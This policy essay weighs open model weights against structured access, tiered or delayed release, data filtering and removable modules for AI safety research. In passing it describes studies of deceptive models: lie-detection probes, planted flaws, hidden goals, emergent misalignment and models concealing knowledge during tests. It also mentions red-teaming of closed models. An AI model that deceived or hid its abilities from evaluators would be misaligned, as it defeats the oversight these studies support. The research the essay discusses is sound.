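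With 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers, the first request can average the activations for each group on the server and return two lists of 16,384 numbers, one number for each unit of the layer's width. The researcher subtracts one list from the other to get the direction. A second request scores a new set of answers and returns one number for each. A third subtracts part of the direction from the activations while the model is writing, to test whether the model becomes more honest. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate a similar change on Llama 3.1 8B, where setting three internal values made the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

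For this experiment, NDIF is better than downloadable weights for most academics, who couldn't run the model themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 used weak models, although much more capable open models were available. They suspect that hardware and engineering are part of the reason.

NDIF doesn't host closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the same design while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. Compared with someone who had downloaded the weights, a researcher using such a service could no longer:

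- keep the model, or continue after the company retired it or closed the account
- run the experiment on another machine to check that the company had used the right model and returned the right numbers
- develop an idea without showing the code to the company whose model it might embarrass
- give other groups a modified model to examine, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with *AuditBench*
- copy the weights to start a new training run, as Anthropic's method for turning activations into text requires, unless the company also hosted that training

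The company would also have to reveal some of the model's design. To write a request, an NNsight user first downloads an outline of the model that includes the names and sizes of its parts but not its weights. A company that wanted to keep this outline secret would have to disguise it, and researchers would then know less about what they were measuring.

### What researchers could get in 2025 and 2026

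Six of the ten programmes that Lavinda examined came from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered researchers API credits and seats in their chat products. Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific groups, enough for 400 teams of 25 people. These seats are for science in general, so a chemist may use one to write code rather than to test Claude's safety.

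Credits and seats let researchers prompt models more but don't give them access to the models' internals. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the commercial services for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black-box only. A group that studies flattery could do a lot with free credits, but a group that trains probes would still need an open model.

It is also unclear how much safety research these programmes support. Seven of the ten published no measure of use or results. Lavinda didn't count the number of awards as such a measure, because someone can be awarded access and never use it.

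Outside evaluators sometimes get more, such as a model's raw reasoning or a version without refusals, but Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had only black-box access and little information about the model. The evaluation group METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's internal results contradicted its own. OpenAI told METR that they did not, which was more than most evaluators get, but METR had to take the statement on trust.

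European rules may not change this much. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues think a company could meet the lowest of the code's three standards with black-box access and minimal information, and that the highest standard corresponds to white-box access.

Public services offer deeper access, but to models that are already open. Researchers and teachers can use NDIF's hardware if they have a US affiliation or an American collaborator. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European version with the same design but smaller processors. Argonne National Laboratory runs a separate service with about 35 models, around 10 of them loaded at any time, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*. The models include open ones from Google, Meta and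 OpenAI, and some that Argonne built.

NDIF has light publication terms, asking users to cite its paper and send an email about their work. Evaluators of closed models may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which Charnock and colleagues recommend as one way to protect company secrets. These agreements can reasonably cover a model's design, but if they also cover the evaluator's findings, the public may learn only what the company chooses to release.

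### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Some researchers test closed models without joining any programme. They buy an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which may break the company's terms of use. An automated abuse filter can't easily distinguish a researcher asking for bomb instructions from someone who wants to build a bomb, so the company may close the account in the middle of a study. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit.

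In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked companies to offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or ban people who tested their models in good faith and followed set rules. The rules might require testers to protect other users' data and report a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) compared how companies enforced their terms and handled reports of vulnerabilities. It recommended that an independent body run a researcher access programme, which would also let banned researchers seek help outside the company.

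American law only partly protects outside testers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This policy more clearly covers someone looking for a way to steal data from a chatbot than someone testing whether it lies. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI researchers from the ban on bypassing digital locks. A company's promise not to sue would help researchers under both laws, but it cannot bind prosecutors.

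Even complete legal protection would not give researchers access to a model's activations. It would mainly help people who test models by prompting them, who depend least on open weights. Someone who tests a downloaded model has no account to lose, though a licence may still limit what they can do with the model.

### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said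 AI companies should police themselves.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The hiring deadline therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards behind the controls that the auditors will check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

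Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications.

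An auditor can read internal test results and question staff about a model before its release, which no outside critic can do. But the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, agrees on the scope and decides whether to renew the contract. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board. Even an honest auditor would mostly check whether the company's controls work, and might never ask about a danger the controls were not designed for.

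This arrangement could miss findings like emergent misalignment. An audit plan would have been very unlikely to include training a model on insecure code and then asking it about unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues needed only a service that OpenAI then offered to paying customers, and other groups could try the same experiment on open models without asking OpenAI.

Financial auditing has the same weakness. Ernst & Young had access to the German payments company Wirecard and approved its accounts for years, while Financial Times journalists relying on leaked documents reported signs of fraud. The case is a good reason to have critics who don't need the company's permission, as well as auditors.

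### When supervised access could replace a download

Whether structured access is an adequate substitute depends on the experiment. A researcher who only needs to prompt a model may need just a stable version, enough credits and protection from being banned. Research that now depends on weights would need access that meets all the conditions below.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
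| Researchers can read and change activations, and fine-tune with their own methods, on models near the frontier | NDIF allows much of this on open models; company programmes mostly offer credits and seats |
| Someone other than the developer decides on applications, by a fixed date | Developers decide who may study their closed models |
| The same model version stays available for years | OpenAI is about to shut down GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions |
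| A second group can get the same access to check a result | This depends on the developer |
| The developer can ask for a short delay to fix a security flaw, but can't block publication | NDIF asks only for a citation and an email; agreements with companies can be stricter |
| The developer can't sue or ban people who test in good faith | This rests mostly on companies' voluntary promises |

No current programme meets all six conditions for a closed frontier model. NDIF comes closest in depth and freedom to publish, but it hosts only models whose developers have already released the weights. If releases stopped, NDIF's models would become outdated, as would the open models researchers run themselves. By solving the hardware problem, NDIF usefully supplements open weights, but it can't replace them until companies put closed models on it or a similar service.

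Some of the missing pieces are feasible to build. Anthropic built an internal system called Garçon, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues date to 2021, so that its staff could inspect large models remotely. Garçon runs any code a user sends, and several people can't safely share one copy of a model, so Anthropic would need a more restricted design for outsiders, like the one NDIF already has. It is harder to get companies to give up control over who may use such a system and what its users may publish.

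Choosing the users is difficult even for a neutral body. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a programme that selects people by expertise may overlook contributions nobody expected. EleutherAI's volunteers would have looked like weak applicants to most such programmes in 2020. An independent body could reduce this problem by giving everyone some access to older models and keeping strict checks for the newest and most dangerous ones.

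As Greenblatt noted, better access to closed models would weaken the case for releasing dangerous ones. Before banning the publication of weights above a capability threshold, a government could test whether that access was good enough. It could ask several outside groups, including one the company dislikes, to repeat a published white-box experiment, such as the lie-detection study, on a closed model. Unless they could finish the work, have another group check it, and publish the result without the company's approval, the ban would take away much of what open weights now give researchers.

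## Publishing weights later, in part or with safeguards

Structured access does not yet let outside researchers do everything they can do with downloaded weights, so some people want developers to keep publishing weights but make each release less dangerous. A developer could wait before publishing, publish only the models that pass certain tests, train a model without the most dangerous knowledge, or publish only part of what it has.

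| Proposal | What the developer publishes, and when | Who gets it | Risk it reduces | Main cost to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Every model, after a set time | Everyone | Attacks that defenders can prepare for in that time | Work on recent models |
| Tiers | Safer models at once, riskier ones later or never | Everyone, or approved users only | Misuse of the most capable models | Work on models that fail the tests |
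| Filtered training data | A model that never studied certain subjects | Everyone | Misuse of that knowledge | Studies of how models use the knowledge |
| Removable modules | A model without its dangerous parts | Everyone; approved users may get the rest | Misuse of that knowledge | The same studies, for people without approval |
| Small models only | The smaller members of a family | Everyone | Misuse of abilities that need a large model | Work on those abilities |
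| Model organisms | Weak models with planted flaws | Everyone | Most misuse, since they add little ability | Discovery of flaws nobody planted |
| Restricted downloads | Full weights, after vetting | Approved researchers | Misuse by people who would fail the vetting | Work by everyone else |

### A 12-month delay

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that open models would ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that people have time to examine the biggest risks and prepare for them. The author believed open models were already about that far behind and saw no need for a rule yet. If they seemed likely to catch up, the author would require a disclosure period before anyone published the weights. During that period, defenders could use the new model, perhaps through an API. Similarly, people who find a software flaw customarily tell the software's maker privately and wait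 for a fix before telling everyone else. The author took the idea of a disclosure period from the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, but wanted its length fixed so that bureaucracy and special interests couldn't prolong it.

Open models are now months behind closed ones, so such a rule is arguably due. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after its release in June 2026. It found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and that its cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

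If Z.AI had been required to hold GLM-5.2 for 12 months after finishing it, it would publish the model in June 2027, 18 months after GPT-5.2 and 16 months after Opus 4.6. A rule could instead count the 12 months from when a closed model first reached the same level. Z.AI could then publish in February 2027, a year after Opus 4.6. This fits the goal of a one-year gap better, but someone would have to decide which closed model was equivalent, and CAISI's tests yield two different equivalents for a single model.

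A 12-month hold on every finished model would have kept Kimi K3 from researchers until July 2027. Today they would be working with models from late 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2. The loss would at least stay about the same from year to year, whereas under a freeze it would keep growing.

The benefit of a delay depends on how long a defence takes. Suppose closed models acquire a dangerous ability in January 2027 and an open developer matches them five months later. Without a rule, attackers can download a model with that ability in June 2027. A 12-month hold moves that date to June 2028, 17 months after the ability first appeared.

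| Time needed to build the defence | Exposure without the delay | Exposure with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None |
| 12 months | 7 months | None |
| 36 months | 31 months | 19 months |

The delay eliminates the exposure only if the defence takes between 5 and 17 months. Programmers can repair many software flaws in less than 5 months. For a weaponised pandemic virus, Anthropic expects the defence to take years in the best case, so a 12-month delay would shorten the exposure without preventing it.

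A fixed delay also relies on a model's age, which becomes a poor guide to its danger once older models are dangerous too. In this example, even a model two years behind the frontier would have the ability by January 2029. After that, every new flagship model that developers published would be dangerous, even if they followed the rule. No fixed delay is long enough if attackers gain an advantage over defenders in the long run. The forum post's author expects this to happen, partly because human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

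### The two-week wait for GLM-5.3

Z.AI tried a much shorter disclosure period in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and said the model was good enough at exploiting them to justify holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

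eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Unless maintainers had already fixed some of them, they would have had to fix 174 a day to finish before the weights came out. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix one. The wait hardly hindered safety researchers, but it probably didn't help defenders much either.

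OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, and have set no end date for this restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.AI's temporary guardrails. Registration protects for longer, but outside researchers get only the access the two companies choose to give.

### Release that depends on tests

A developer can avoid arbitrary dates by widening access only as evidence comes in. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines published in July 2026 after releasing its Inkling models, describes a series of stages. Defenders get early use of a model through an API, and vetted defenders can fine-tune it. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access. The public then gets monitored access, and publication of the weights may follow. A model too dangerous to publish today could become publishable later, as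 defences improve.

The fine-tuning stage would be more useful to researchers than most companies' services, because Thinking Machines lets users of its Tinker service supply their own formula for scoring a model's mistakes. The company earns money from Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour that stage. The company had not yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next.

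*Beyond the Binary* and the framework by Tse and colleagues set out more formal tiers.

| | *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025) | Tse and colleagues (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, using thresholds and methods that government AI safety institutes would lead in writing | Developers, with outside audits for models that surpass the closed frontier |
| What stops full release | A lack of credible evidence that people can manage the risks | Crossing a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome, such as a biological threat |
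| What happens to borderline models | Downloads for credentialed researchers, or use in a sandbox without the raw weights | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or an API while the developer evaluates the weights |
| Who can appeal | No route proposed | No route proposed |

The two proposals differ most in how much they rely on the developer's judgment. *Beyond the Binary* gives public institutes the lead on standards because companies' own safety practices vary widely. It points out that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially dangerous, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Tse and colleagues address their framework to developers, including Z.AI, which helped write it and would use it to judge its own releases.

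Their tests are stricter in that a developer has to assess the most dangerous version of the model that a well-resourced outsider could make, and must set its thresholds lower than it would for a closed model. Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society could withstand the harm, so a model might be safe to publish once DNA suppliers screen their orders. But a developer can't limit published weights to well-prepared countries, so anyone could download the model and use it where nobody screens orders.

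The lack of an appeals process affects some people more than others. While the rules are voluntary, a developer that disagrees with a refusal can reverse it. If a government adopted the rules, the developer would need something like the court review that Vagle proposes for licensing. Researchers who want to study a withheld model, and members of the public who think a release is reckless, would have nobody to complain to under either proposal. An independent body could hear complaints from both groups, and could order supervised access to a model without ordering its publication. Such access would be valuable for red-line models, because Tse and colleagues offer vetted researchers access only to borderline ones.

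DeepSeek published its own version of tiers on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company would test every model it planned to publish without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek would compare the model with existing ones:

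- **L1:** weaker than the best open model. DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open model, but weaker than the frontier. DeepSeek must also analyse how close it comes to the red lines.
- **L3:** at or above the frontier. DeepSeek can publish it only if that analysis shows an adequate safety margin.

Under DeepSeek's document, a committee of at least seven people from the company's own teams has to approve the release of anything at L2 or L3, and it can invite outside experts. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so it is unclear whether the company still intends to follow it.

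The levels depend on what competitors have released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model scores 75. A DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be at L2 and need the extra analysis. If another company then published a model that scored 80, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1, although it would be just as dangerous. One careless release could therefore loosen the rule for everyone who follows it. Fixed red lines don't have this weakness, provided developers check every model against them.

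### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

All these rules would be less restrictive if developers could make capable models that were safe to publish. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data keeps the model from acquiring that knowledge. The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, which defended open release in 2021.

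Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion fragments of text. They searched the training documents for terms common in research relevant to biological threats. In the strictest version, they discarded every document with two or more, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

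The team tested what the filtered models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% of them right, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In another test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

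The team then tried to teach the missing biology back to the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models withstood when developers had instead tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

The extra text was still a small amount, less than 0.06% of the models' original training text, and *Open Technical Problems* (March 2026) notes that such an attempt may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be the bigger obstacle, because collecting it takes money and expert knowledge. Nobody has measured how much harder this obstacle makes misuse.

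The filtered models still answered well when the team included a passage containing the relevant dangerous information with the question. Another safeguard, added after training, reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards the team tested withstood every attack. A person who already has the right documents may gain less from a model's help, though a capable model could still explain and combine them.

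Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. Cyber skills may be especially hard to filter, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

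Results at larger companies have been mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's filtering cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, relative to random guessing, without reducing its useful abilities. OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Thinking Machines hopes it will work for biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, but warns that a model with good general reasoning might work out what the developer had removed. Tests on a 6.9-billion-weight model can't show whether Kimi K3, which is about 400 times larger, could do this.

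Most of the safety research discussed so far could continue on filtered models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie detectors don't depend on virology, for example, and a researcher could still give a filtered model a hidden goal. But a model without dangerous knowledge is poorly suited to studying how models use that knowledge or whether they conceal it during tests. It is also poorly suited to studying whether refusals are reliable, because its refusals are weak evidence of how a model with that knowledge would respond.

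Filtering can also create new research material. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models, so that others can compare a model that never learned a subject with one that did. The unfiltered model is weaker than other open models of its size, which made it reasonable to publish. A company that filtered its flagship model would probably not release the unfiltered version, if it trained one at all.

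### Modules that a developer can remove

Training two versions of a frontier model would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The developer adds a small module for each dangerous subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on virology text, the software updates the virology module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes leaves unchanged. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete before release.

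During training on general text, the software occasionally turns on a module at random so that the model will work with or without it. With four modules, one training run produces 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible versions of the model, whereas a developer who relied on filtering would have to train 16 models.

The team first tried this on children's stories, with modules for topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and material about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed almost as much knowledge as never training on the subject, and that knowledge was hard to restore with further training. The method worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, as may be the case with real collections of text.

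They repeated the experiment on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They scored each model, with its virology module removed, by how far through training an ordinary model of the same size was when it predicted virology text equally well, so 0.5 means halfway. The scores fell as the models grew, so by this measure removal was more effective in larger models. But a large model without its virology module still predicted virology text better than a small one without its module, and a person seeking help with a weapon would care about this absolute performance.

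Anthropic has not used the method in its products, and the team had not yet worked out how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic nevertheless cited this research in July as a possible way to make open models safer. If the method works at full scale, a company could publish a model without its virology module and give the complete version to approved biosecurity laboratories. Approved safety researchers could compare the same model with and without the dangerous knowledge, which would be better than studying either version alone.

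However, the arrangement would create a new target for thieves, because anyone who stole the module could combine it with the rest of the model, which would be public. Filtering the data avoids this risk because it leaves no module to steal.

### Sixteen unsolved problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 problems that researchers would have to solve to manage open models well, and groups them by stage of a model's life.

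| Stage | Number | What researchers don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which harms filtering prevents, how to filter at scale and in many languages, and whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text |
| Training against tampering | 3 | How to make safeguards last, how to change a model's beliefs without side effects, and how to stop it using dangerous information it finds |
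| Testing | 4 | How to standardise tests, what counts as the worst case, which attacks and defences matter most, and how to check thousands of models |
| Staged deployment | 3 | Whether outsiders could reconstruct the hidden part of a model, whether a divided model can run fast enough, and whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing | 3 | How to tell which model someone is using and how it has changed since release |

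The testing problems affect every tiered proposal, because a tier is only as reliable as the test used to assign models to it. Testing a model before release with its safeguards deliberately trained away is not an industry standard. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model whose developer had reported doing so. Thinking Machines did the same for Inkling in July and found that it gave no more help with weapons or hacking than other open models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling.

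In one form of staged deployment, users run some layers of a model themselves and the company runs the rest. Researchers could read activations in the public layers, but the signal they want might be in the private ones. The computers would also have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. Encryption that lets people run a model without seeing its weights currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

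### Small models and model organisms

A company can keep its flagship model's weights private and publish those of smaller models from the same family, as Alibaba does with Qwen. Much safety research can be done on these smaller models. They are most useful if they come in several sizes with similar training data, because researchers can then see whether a method improves or fails as models grow. If a probe worked on models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, researchers could predict its performance on the flagship and ask the company to check. Without that check, the prediction would be untested on the model that matters most.

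The harm to research is greatest for behaviour that small models can't show, such as concealment during long tasks. A company also chooses which related models to publish, and could leave out the size at which an embarrassing behaviour first appears.

Model organisms pose even less risk if developers build them on models that are already public. O'Brien and colleagues want larger organisms to test whether data filtering still works in more capable models. A company could publish some each year by applying its latest training methods to an old or small base model. Outside researchers would have new models on which to test lie detectors and auditing methods, and everyone could compare results on them.

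Researchers would learn how well they can find planted flaws, but much less about flaws that nobody expected, such as emergent misalignment, because nobody can plant a flaw they don't yet know about.

### Downloads for approved researchers

For white-box work, the best substitute for publication is to let only approved researchers download the weights, because this avoids most of the limits of remote execution. *Beyond the Binary* compares this to the UK Biobank, which gives medical data to vetted scientists. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published the paper, also suggests that in future some weights might be available only to verified users.

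In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, approving them case by case for non-commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. The leak helped many researchers whom Meta had not approved. It did little obvious damage because the models were weak by today's standards, but a similar leak of a model that could help build a biological weapon would be irreversible.

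The risk grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose each approved group has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, through theft or carelessness, and the groups' risks are independent. With 20 groups, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

With 200 groups, the chance of a leak is about 63%. A programme broad enough to replace open release for safety research would therefore be likely to leak, unless universities protected the weights much better than this estimate assumes. A narrower programme would be safer but would exclude most of the people who now depend on downloads.

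A developer could mark each group's copy so that it could trace a leak to its source. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such marks with some effort, but the marks make anonymous misuse harder. The marks might also encourage approved groups to be careful. Even so, approved groups could share a modified model only with each other. A project like *AuditBench* would therefore reach far fewer people, and a student with a new idea would have to find an approved laboratory before testing it.
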